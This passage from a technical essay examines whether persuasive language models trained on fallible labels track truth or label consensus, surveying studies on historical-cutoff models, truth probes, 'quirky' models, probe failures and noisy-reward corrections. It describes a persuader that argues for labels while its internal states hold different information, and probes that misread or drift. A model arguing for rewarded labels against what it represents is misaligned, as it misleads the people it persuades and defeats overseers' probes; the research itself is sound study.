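A stricter version would use models that have never read about the change. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from 1700 to 1913 for *A Language Model from 1913*. They checked its cutoff with 2,344 historical events, and the model gave increasingly low probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913, as it should. They didn't test claims that later science overturned. Another release, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, pairs a model trained on pre-1931 text with a modern model with the same architecture and training compute.

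An experimenter could test for label-tracking by comparing a model pretrained only on text up to 1930 with a similar model pretrained on modern text. The historical model would serve as a baseline. Its answers alone can't show label-tracking, because an argument for a theory that physicists abandoned in 1950 may follow from sound reasoning about the earlier text. The experimenter would train both models on verdicts from 1930 and compare their answers on overturned claims that were not in that training. The modern model's pretraining text includes the later evidence, so if it returns to the old verdicts nearly as often as the historical model does, the labels have overridden that evidence. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

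It would have two practical problems. Later information leaks into historical text through library stamps, catalog notes and modern introductions. Luo and colleagues report that a model with a 1930 cutoff correctly named the US president of 1936. The second problem is that historical models are weak. Luo and colleagues' model answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model, so some of its "outdated" answers would just be mistakes.

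Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report the nearest experiment with training in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. For each of 15 historical characters, they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 300 answers written in the character's voice. They then presented a false belief of the period as something the model had said, such as Darwin's presumed belief that an invisible "aether" carries light, and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model defended the belief only 14% of the time. When asked a further question that depended on the belief, it reasoned from the false claim 34.5% of the time. After a longer procedure that also trained the model on descriptions of itself as the character, the two rates rose to 62% and 70%.

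So a model can learn to talk like a person from 1880 without defending that person's errors, though more intensive training can change this. But the model was prompted to play the character, and a persuader would not be. It is also unclear what it means when a model gives way under a challenge, because it may be deferring to the person asking. A persuader that was rewarded for holding its ground might defend the old verdict much more often.

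### Changing the labeler

Another test keeps the facts the same and changes what the prompt says about the labelers. The experimenter gives the persuader the old book's depth for Lake Orrin and the full sonar survey. One version of the prompt mentions that the labelers use the old book, and another that they use the survey. A truth-tracker should argue for the same depth both times, while a label-tracker should switch to the depth given by the labelers' source.

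The experimenter has to change the labeler while keeping the source of the evidence the same. If one version of the prompt attributes the figure of 212 meters to a sonar team and the other attributes it to an anonymous post, even a model that tracks truth perfectly should be less confident in the second version, because the source is part of the evidence. Most existing experiments change the source.

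The largest of these studies, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 disputed topics. The models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten descriptions of its author, for a total of 192,000 ratings. With no author named, average agreement was generally above 90%. All four models agreed less when the author was "a person from China". Agreement fell most for the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, by about 6% overall and 24% on international politics. In one case, it rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to hold the opposite view.

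The statement was identical in both versions, so the rating depended on something other than its content. But many of the topics are questions of value with no true answer, and a preference about authors differs from a prediction of a labeler's verdict. The experiment shows that a label-tracker *could* respond to a named labeler and suggests how large that response can be.

Two other designs suggest improvements. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a model rated the same policy argument several times in one conversation, each time with a different attribution, and in several runs the rating changed with the attribution. The paper calls this effect a hypothesis because each rating may have depended on the earlier ones, so a test should present each version in a separate conversation. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studies how models respond to the stated confidence of other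 models, using fifteen facts, fifteen common myths and fifteen uncertain statements. If a model moves toward its peers equally on facts and myths, it is agreeing with them rather than weighing evidence. The same mixture would help in testing for label tracking, because a model that follows the labeler on known myths is much more worrying than one that does so only on uncertain claims.

The version with a named labeler, fixed evidence and a persuader is still only a proposal, and it has its own confound. A model told who will grade its answer may take this as a hint about what the question means, as the human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had to. It would then be following what looks like an instruction. If training has fitted a persuader to a particular set of labelers, it could also track labels without responding to the prompt. An answer that changes with the named labeler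 is therefore better evidence of label-tracking than an unchanged answer is of truth-tracking.

### True claims in a category that is usually false

Labelers mark most conspiracy theories "false", and they are usually right. A persuader can therefore get nearly all of the reward by learning to argue against anything that sounds like a conspiracy. The few conspiracy theories that are true would expose this shortcut. For example, the CIA did run secret mind control experiments in the 1950s and 1960s under the name MK Ultra.

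Researchers use the same shortcut when they need many doubtful claims. In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues note that not all conspiracy theories are false, but use the category as a stand-in for claims with little credibility. That's reasonable for measuring persuasion, but a trainer who used the category to label claims as false would teach the persuader the rule this test is meant to detect.

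In an earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 Americans about a conspiracy theory that each of them believed, and the conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average. In 1.2% of cases, the participant had named a conspiracy that was unambiguously true. For these people, the conversation raised belief by an estimated 6.5 points on a 100-point scale, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −39 to +52, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction.

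The researchers also report that the effect on true conspiracies differed from the effect on the others by about 21 points, with an interval from 8 to 33. This difference is statistically significant, but it is hard to reconcile with the first interval, because it depends on the estimate for the true cases and wouldn't normally be known more precisely than that estimate. The two figures presumably come from different statistical models. Neither is strong evidence, since perhaps two dozen people were involved.

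The study also wasn't designed to find out what the model was tracking. The instructions told it to argue against whatever theory the participant believed, so it couldn't choose a side. If participants' belief in true conspiracies didn't fall, the model may have conceded the facts, or the participants may have had good evidence. A reporter for Semafor tried the chatbot on Operation Northwoods, a real proposal by US officials to stage attacks on Americans and blame Cuba. The chatbot agreed that there was evidence of such a plan, then pointed out that nobody had carried it out. This reply summarized the facts fairly while still arguing against the theory, as the instructions required.

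A proper test would let the persuader choose which side to argue and would avoid famous cases such as MK Ultra. Reference books now describe MK Ultra as real, so a model that tracks labels would get it right too. The test would instead use true claims that labelers still mark "false", or obscure claims for which the experimenter supplies the documents.

The documents matter because a claim's category is legitimate evidence. If only 5% of claims in a category are true, a truth-tracker that knows nothing else about a claim should argue against it. Suppose it then reads documents that are 100 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true rise from 1 to 19 to 100 to 19, or a probability of 84%. A truth-tracker should now argue for the claim, while a persuader that has learned to expect "false" labels throughout the category would keep arguing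 against it.

### Corrected labels are labels too

Each of these tests compares the model's answer with one that somebody regards as correct. A skeptic can reply that this person is just another labeler. A model that agrees with three lexicographers may be tracking their opinions, and a model that gives the latest medical verdict may be tracking the latest consensus. On this view, the tests can show which set of labelers a model tracks, but not whether it tracks the truth instead.

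The objection is largely right about word senses, because the correct sense of a word is little more than how competent speakers would understand it. The objection also applies to many scientific test sets. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) takes its reference labels from curated databases and acknowledges that the labels can inherit the databases' gaps and delays. It also says that the scientific literature is not itself the truth, so it allows a third verdict for inconclusive claims.

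But a correction can be useful without being beyond doubt. What it needs is a low error rate and errors that are independent of those in the original labels. Suppose the original labels are wrong 5% of the time and a new measurement is wrong 1% of the time, independently. When the two disagree about a true-or-false claim, the odds that the label is the one at fault are

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.99}{0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 5.2$$

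The measurement is then right in about 84% of the disagreements. That's good but not decisive, since a model would be penalized for a correct answer in about one in six disagreements. If the measurement is wrong only once in a thousand cases, it is right in about 98% of the disagreements.

Three kinds of evidence can be both reliable and independent of what labelers believe. The validity of a computer-checked mathematical proof doesn't depend on how many experts expected the result. A sonar survey can measure a lake's depth without relying on published figures. Later events can settle a forecast whose outcome no labeler could have looked up when the model made it. People still have to record these results and can make mistakes, but there is no reason to expect those mistakes to match popular misconceptions. If a model's answers consistently match such evidence when the labels don't, the hypothesis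 that it tracks a different group of labelers doesn't explain them very well.

These cases cover only part of what a persuader would argue about. Almost no public dispute has a mathematical proof. Measurement can settle more disputes, but even in medicine, where researchers can run controlled trials, it often leaves the question open. Of the 16,501 questions that Vladika and colleagues drew from Cochrane reviews, 6,878 (42%) had the verdict "not enough information". Political claims are often even harder to settle because they mix facts with predictions and values, and some disputes about past events, such as the origin of the coronavirus, may never be settled.

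A model's record on settled claims may also not carry over to disputed ones. Labels tend to be accurate where proof or measurement is easy, so a model that tracks labels would do well there too. It could even learn to recognize such claims, as it learned to recognize the lakes, and be careful with arithmetic while repeating the consensus on everything else. So failure on settled claims is strong evidence that a persuader doesn't track truth, but success is weaker evidence that it does.

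Testing the model on claims that were in dispute when training ended and were settled by later events avoids some of this problem, because the model could not tell in advance which claims anyone would be able to check. A developer could freeze a persuader, record which side it takes on several hundred open questions, and wait. If it tracks truth, it should do better than the majority view of the labelers at the time, particularly on the questions where that majority turned out to be wrong. Such a test might take years, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model. It would also favor disputes that tend to get settled, such as those about the result of a trial or the effect of a new law.

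## Can a model's internal states show the difference?

If a persuader argues that Lake Orrin is 188 meters deep, its answers can't show whether it learned the correct figure of 212, but its internal activations might. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes a statement. A truth probe uses these numbers to classify the statement as true or false.

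### How a truth probe works

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes in the usual way. They gave Llama models short statements labeled true or false, on subjects such as cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. For each one they recorded the activations of a single layer at the end of the statement, the only position that has taken in the whole text. If $h$ is this list of numbers, a common kind of probe computes

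$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that bring $p$ close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. To read the probe, a researcher gives the model a new statement and computes $p$ from its activations. Researchers call $w$ the truth direction, because shifting the activations along it raises the reading.

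To check that such probes find something the model has learned, Bao and colleagues also trained them on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The probes reached 1.0 on the real model and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random copy.

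They also trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes beat chance on all six topics for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but on none for the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A probe that only detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would fail this test, since "Paris is not in France" contains the same pair. Beating chance doesn't require high accuracy, but the result suggests that capable models represent something more general than word associations.

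### Truth or common opinion

That something could still be either truth or what people widely assert. On easy facts, the two give the same readings:

| Statement | Reading if the probe follows truth | Reading if it follows common opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | High | High |
| Paris is in Japan | Low | Low |
| Lake Orrin is 188 meters deep | Low | High |
| Lake Orrin is 212 meters deep | High | Low |

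Probe training sets consist almost entirely of statements like the two about Paris. A simplified model shows what a probe might learn from them. Suppose the activations contain one feature for truth, $T$, and another for common opinion, $C$, each equal to +1 or −1, with strengths $s_T$ and $s_C$. Because $T = C$ on every training statement, any mixture of the two features can fit the labels. Most training methods penalize large weights, so they put more weight on the stronger feature, and the score becomes proportional to

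$$s_T^2\,T + s_C^2\,C$$

If the features are equally strong, they cancel out on both claims about Lake Orrin. If the common-opinion feature is twice as strong, the score for "212 meters" is −3/5 of the score for an ordinary truth. The probe would then classify the correct depth as false, even though all its training labels were correct.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why a model might form a feature for common opinion. They trained very small models on sequences that each contained two facts, such as a country's capital and a politician's nationality. The facts in a sequence were either both correct or both random, so recognizing an error in one helped the model predict the other. The models developed a direction that separated true sequences from false ones, but "true" here meant the answer that most often accompanied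 the subject in the training data. For a model trained on dozens of copies of the old survey, that answer would be 188 meters. A large model can also draw on other evidence, such as the sonar survey, so this toy result only gives reason to suspect that a large model would form such a feature.

Common tests of probes exclude many of the claims that could show whether a model's internal states distinguish truth from consensus. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers to each question and discards the question if the model's answers disagree with the answer key. This suits its purpose of testing whether probes can recover knowledge that the model demonstrably has. But it removes questions on which the model shares a common misconception and, if the key repeats a popular error, questions that the model answers correctly.

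### Beliefs that people used to hold

Sturgeon and colleagues tested probes on claims that were once widely believed. For each of 15 historical characters, a language model wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed, such as claims about the aether for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected. A probe that tracks truth should give both sets low readings. If playing Darwin changes what the probed model treats as true, the readings should rise mainly for the statements he would have believed.

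The researchers trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements, then induced the characters in four ways: a prompt describing the character, a list of biographical facts in the conversation, fine-tuning on in-character answers, and the longer character training. In one middle layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the prompt lowered the probe's average score for every kind of statement. The score fell by 1.88 for falsehoods the character would have rejected and 1.61 for truths the character would have known, but only 0.91 for falsehoods the character would have believed.

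Because role-play shifts all the scores, Sturgeon and colleagues mostly report the difference between the believed and rejected falsehoods. In a later layer, role-play raised the scores of the believed falsehoods relative to the rejected ones by 0.86 with the prompt, 0.93 with fine-tuning, 0.56 with character training and 0.46 with 32 biographical facts. Some of this effect doesn't depend on the particular character. In the middle layer, 32 facts about the right person produced a difference of 0.88, while 32 facts about other characters produced 0.67.

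On a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, fine-tuning raised the believed statements only from about 0.38 to 0.43, far below the 0.86 for truths of the period. The starting value shows that a plausible old error can get a middling reading without any role-play. Character training had a larger effect, about 0.12 to 0.20 relative to the rejected falsehoods, depending on the layer.

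The largest shift came from a different kind of training, on bad medical advice, which raised the probe's readings of statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28. Training on narrow harmful data like this can change a model's behavior broadly, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training can evidently move a probe's readings a long way on subjects the training data never mentioned.

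Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Without role-play, the truth probe gave the two groups similar average scores, −1.10 for believed falsehoods and −0.97 for rejected ones, compared with +0.41 for truths of the period. The model apparently represents what people of an era believed separately from whatever the truth probe measures. The 95.2% may be inflated because a language model wrote the two groups from different instructions, so they may differ in style.

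This is encouraging for anyone who wants to probe a persuasive model, since it suggests that a model can represent a group's opinion without treating it as true. But present-day sources all reject the aether, so truth and current opinion agree on every statement in the experiment, and a probe that tracked current opinion would have given the same readings. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief. A depth that every reference book repeats is very likely to appear in text, so a probe that tracked likelihood could give it a high score even if it is wrong.

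The readings are related to behavior, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.21). The fine-tuned model defended about 7% of the statements whose scores were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

After training a model, an experimenter also has to choose between the original probe and a new one. After character training, a newly trained probe pointed in quite a different direction from the original, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40. Only the new probe gave lower readings to modern truths that the character's era had rejected. An experimenter who probes a persuader before and after training could find the same disagreement.

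### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, came closer to a persuader's situation by training models on systematic label errors. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets. The training labels were correct if the prompt mentioned Alice and followed a wrong rule if it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob's labels marked a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high, and treated a region's largest city as its capital.

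The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, then tested them on prompts with Bob. In the middle layers, the probes' outputs mostly matched the correct answer, even though the model had learned to give Bob's. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Bob's answers and Alice's. On questions harder than any it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that imitated Bob and 0.87 for one trained on Alice's correct labels.

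In later layers, the readings sometimes followed Bob's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer that works nearly as well as the best one on data like the probe's training data. Choosing the layer with the highest score could produce a probe that predicts the model's output.

This is the best evidence that a model can learn systematically wrong labels and still represent the right answers. It is limited as evidence about persuasive models in two ways. Half of the setup rewarded correct answers, so the models still needed to represent the truth to answer for Alice, whereas a persuasive model has only one set of labels. Most of Bob's rules were also invented, so the models had not been trained on thousands of pages that agreed with him.

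The rule about capitals most resembles a real misconception, since people often assume that the largest city is the capital, but the models barely learned it. On the harder questions, AUROC was 0.89 for the imitation of Bob and 0.93 for Alice, a gap too small to show how much a probe can recover.

### When another feature is more prominent

A probe that learns from labels can learn their errors too, so some researchers have tried to find the truth direction without labels. The method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), called contrast-consistent search, pairs each question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no". It then looks for a probe whose two readings, $p^+$ and $p^-$, make this loss small:

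$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two readings to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second term keeps the probe from giving the useless answer of one half every time. In an early test, the researchers put wrong answers to other questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

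Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, both terms of the loss are zero if the probe gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the feature is present and the reverse when it is absent. Such features include "most people would answer yes" and "the question ends with the word banana".

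The feature the method finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations. In one experiment, a model with 70 billion parameters judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The prompt described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees, then gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes trained without labels predicted Alice's opinion, largely regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer, so the result doesn't prove that the model represents her beliefs. A probe trained on correct labels still predicted the review's sentiment well, so the activations did contain that information.

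They also tried TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This material is the most relevant to persuasive models, but they used it mainly to test the effect of prompt wording. The label-free probes did poorly with a standard prompt and better when the prompt told the model to take each question literally. If a probe detected only what the model knows, that instruction shouldn't affect its accuracy.

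*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to more methods and more realistic data. One of its datasets consists of PolitiFact statements, each with an accuracy verdict and a political leaning that are uncorrelated with each other. Every method produced labels closer to political leaning when the prompt was for political leaning, as it should. When the prompt was for factual correctness, the labels were still closer to political leaning for every method except combinations of many label-free probes of one type. The methods that failed included a probe trained on labeled comparisons of numbers, where the labels are beyond dispute.

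In the mathematics experiment, each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions. Most lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The model evidently represented the character's stated agreement much more prominently than the form of the text.

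These results fit the simplified model above, in which a probe follows the stronger feature. The PolitiFact experiment is somewhat less damaging than it sounds, because it used an 8-billion-parameter model that had to judge statements without reasoning first. Such a model may not encode whether an obscure political statement is accurate, which would leave little for a probe to find. But a persuasive model will also be given claims whose accuracy it barely encodes, and a confident probe reading on those could reflect who usually makes such claims.

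### Readings that move during a conversation

Arguing for one side throughout a conversation can itself change a probe's reading of a persuader model's internal states. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, probed Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Their first probe reversed its readings when the user said it was "opposite day" and the model should give wrong answers. They therefore included such prompts in the probe's training so that it would track the facts instead of the expected answer.

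Even the improved probe's ratings reversed in longer conversations. After the researchers replayed a conversation in which the model made mystical claims about chakras, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero. The probe's ratings on basic science hardly changed, so it hadn't simply stopped working.

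The experiment most like persuasion used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The readings on questions about consciousness changed with the side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in the model's knowledge, partly because a science fiction story in the conversation had a much weaker effect. They tested only a few conversations, and whether a model is conscious is not settled. But if a persuasive model's readings behave the same way, they will tend to match the side it is arguing, regardless of what it learned about the subject.

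*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found that a probe's reading can also rise because a model sticks to its answer. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then used the same probe, unchanged, for the rest of the conversation. On questions the probe had not seen, its reading rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the user asked again and Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer. The reading also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. After users argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

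Llama 3 8B showed a smaller rise, but the pattern did not hold up on four other models. The analysis was also exploratory, so it justifies caution about some models but does not establish a general rule. Training rewards persuaders for holding a position, so a reading taken late in a conversation could be high just because the persuader has defended the claim several times.

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by measuring the model's internal states on the claim in a new conversation, before the model has taken a side. But this measures the model in a different situation from the one in which it persuades.

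### What a probe could show about a persuader

Suppose a developer runs a probe on all 1,000 claims from the earlier example and compares its readings with the sides a persuader argues for. The probe follows truth and is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. A perfect truth-tracker will conflict with the probe on about 50 claims, all because of probe errors. The label-tracker will conflict with it on about 68, of which 19 are mislabeled lakes. So even for the label-tracker, a single conflict is more likely to be a probe error than a sign of label-tracking.

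The pattern is much clearer if the developer sorts the claims by source, as in the behavioral tests. These are the expected conflicts on the twenty mislabeled lakes:

| Persuader | Probe follows truth | Probe follows common opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracker | 1 | 19 |
| Label-tracker | 19 | 1 |

Nineteen conflicts could therefore mean either that the persuader tracks labels or that the probe follows common opinion. The developer can tell which by checking the recorded labels. If the persuader argues for the label while the probe favors the other side, the model has some information that it leaves out of its argument, which is good evidence of label-tracking. If the persuader argues against the label and the probe agrees with the label, the probe is the more likely cause of the conflict. The developer can make this comparison without clean labels for the lakes, which is the main advantage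 of a probe over behavioral tests.

The probe could still be wrong about the whole group, for example because it handles depths badly. Testing it on lakes whose depths come from reliable surveys would help rule this out. It would also help to know that the persuader argued for the correct depths before its training.

Agreement among the persuader, the probe and the label is much harder to interpret. If all three favor 188 meters, the label may be correct, as most labels are. The result would look the same if the model had never encountered the sonar survey, if the probe followed common opinion, or if persuasion training had changed the activations that the probe reads.

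## What reduces the pull toward label consensus?

Tests and probes may reveal after training that a persuasive model tracks label consensus, but developers would rather prevent this. They can improve the labels, change how the reward uses them, or base the reward on something that no labeler decides. Each remedy leaves some errors in place, and most don't correct errors that all labelers share.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

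A trainer who knows how often labelers make each kind of mistake can use algebra to cancel the average effect of those mistakes. Natarajan and colleagues did this for supervised training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of correction for reinforcement learning.

Let $T$ be 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and let $L$ be 1 for the label "true" and 0 for "false". As before, $a$ is the probability that a true claim gets the label "false", and $c$ is the probability that a false claim gets the label "true". The average label is then

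$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid T] = c + (1-a-c)\,T$$

Solving for $T$ suggests a corrected label:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{L - c}{1 - a - c}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{L} \mid T] = T$$

A single corrected label can be above 1 or below 0, but its average equals the truth. The persuader's reward becomes $(2\hat{L} - 1)\Delta$.

Take the cautious labelers with $a = 0.3$ and $c = 0.02$, and a claim that is true with probability 0.65. Its label is "true" only 46.2% of the time, so under the plain reward, raising belief by 0.3 earns −0.023 on average. The correction turns a "true" label into 1.44 and a "false" label into −0.03. Raising belief by 0.3 then earns 0.565 or −0.318, depending on the label, and the average is

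$$0.462 \times 0.565 - 0.538 \times 0.318 \approx 0.09$$

This is the average reward that perfect labels would give. But the corrected reward is noisier, because dividing by 0.68 spreads the corrected labels further apart. If the two error rates added up to 0.9, the division would spread them ten times as far apart.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, can also undo the correction without anyone noticing. It divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. All the messages in a persuader's group concern one claim and share one label, so the correction multiplies their rewards by the same positive number, and the division cancels it. Cai and colleagues show that the same cancellation happens with right-or-wrong rewards, and they use a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the standard deviation.

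The researchers tested the method on mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When they made the checker accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 20% of right ones, corrected training did nearly as well as training on clean rewards. With a real checker, they had a small language model re-examine some of the rejected answers to estimate how often the checker wrongly rejected answers. A variant of the correction that needs only this rate raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

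Cai and colleagues also tested error rates that varied with answer format. The checker rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Uncorrected training lowered a small model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while corrected training raised it to 31–32%. This is encouraging, but a right answer was still much more likely to earn the reward than a wrong one in every format, so the errors weakened the training signal without reversing it.

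In the group of mislabeled lakes, the correction goes in the wrong direction. A trainer who knows only that 5% of all labels are wrong would set $a = c = 0.05$. For a true claim labeled "false", the corrected label is −0.056, and the persuader's penalty for raising belief by 0.3 grows from 0.3 to 0.333. With this group's actual error rate of 100%, the same formula would reverse the labels. But the trainer can't learn that rate from the labels alone, and a trainer who knew it could simply fix the labels.

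### Spending clean labels where they matter

In November 2026, Li and Cai analyzed how much a trainer should trust each of several flawed sources of labels. Because a student inherits only the errors it can represent, the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. The trainer also can't find the best one by comparing the supervisors' answers, because this reveals where they differ but not the errors they share. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which two supervisors give exactly the same answers, but the student should weight them 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other.

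Clean labels supply the missing information, and fairly few are needed. With $m$ supervisors, the trainer must estimate at most $m-1$ quantities, however complicated the student is. If $d$ of these remain unknown and the trainer has $n$ clean labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most proportional to $d/n$. For five supervisors, $d$ is at most 4, and going from 100 to 400 clean labels cuts that bound to a quarter. In Li and Cai's simulations, the loss roughly doubled each time $d$ doubled. They proved these results for squared error and students that respond linearly to their labels, and all their experiments used synthetic data. The numbers may therefore not carry over to a large language model.

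Better weights also can't correct an error that all the sources share. If every reference book wrongly lists Lake Orrin as 188 meters deep, every weighted average of the books will be 188 meters too. To correct such errors, the trainer has to add the clean labels to the training data as well as use them to rank sources. Even then, clean labels chosen at random may miss these errors, as Li and Cai show for rare kinds of cases.

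In the example of 1,000 claims, sampling by source would correct the labels for all twenty lakes with 118 checks (two for each of the 50 sources, then the old survey's other 18 claims). The truth-tracker and the label-tracker would then both match 970 labels, so the label-tracker would lose its advantage. The same number of random checks would leave most of the lakes labeled with their old depths. Sampling by source works less well for a misconception that appears once or twice in each of many sources, and it doesn't correct mistakes that the checker also makes.

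Language models are a tempting substitute for expensive experts, but adding more of them helps less than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The standard formula for the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

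At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method, which again requires some clean labels.

### Asking labelers what others will say

Even without clean labels, a trainer can get more information from labelers by also asking them to predict one another's answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

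The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know the city is large and historic, and they expect almost everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also expect to be outnumbered. The group therefore predicts more yes answers than it gives, so "no" wins even though most people voted against it. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the group gives more yes answers than it predicted, so the correct majority answer stands.

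Prelec and colleagues built a simple model of the two questions to show why votes and confidence aren't enough. The percentages follow from their assumptions about what ideal respondents know:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes answers predicted by those answering yes | 86% | 50% |
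| Yes answers predicted by those answering no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, yet the right answers differ. Only the predictions distinguish the two questions.

The method's guarantee assumes a large group that includes people who have the deciding evidence. Respondents must also understand how common each answer would be if the claim were true and if it were false, without knowing which is the case. They must answer honestly, and Prelec and colleagues describe a payment scheme that encourages this. If the evidence available to everyone is misleading, the method selects the answer that best fits that evidence.

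Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The researchers also asked art professionals to price paintings. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority got it right only 10% of the time. Each person reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that assumption once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

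At Lake Orrin, the method could work if a few labelers had read the sonar survey. Suppose 8 out of 100 have, and say that the lake is more than 200 meters deep. The other 92 expect 1% of people to say so, and the 8 expect 10%. The average prediction is under 2%, but 8% of labelers give this answer, so the method correctly chooses it over the majority's. If nobody has read the survey, there are no informed answers for the method to pick out.

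The same arithmetic would favor a false fringe belief that is more common than people expect. If 8% of labelers believed a baseless conspiracy theory and the group predicted that only 2% would, the method would select the theory. This can't happen in Prelec and colleagues' model because respondents know how common each answer would be. With real labelers and contested claims, a trainer should probably use the method to find labels worth re-checking rather than to set labels.

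The surprisingly popular method is less promising when the labelers are language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated the models' predictions of each other's answers from how their answers correlate across many questions, instead of asking for the predictions directly. They proved that in their setting, the method favors the right answer by no more on average than a majority vote does. They attribute this to language models having weaker systematic biases than human crowds. However, their main analysis assumes that the models' errors are independent given the right answer, which rules out the shared misconceptions that the method was designed to correct. A variant that reverses the method's logic did beat majority voting on several benchmarks.

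The main drawback of this method for a human-labeled dataset is that each claim needs many labelers and every labeler has to answer two questions. A trainer would probably have to use it on only a small part of the data.

### Rewards from outcomes

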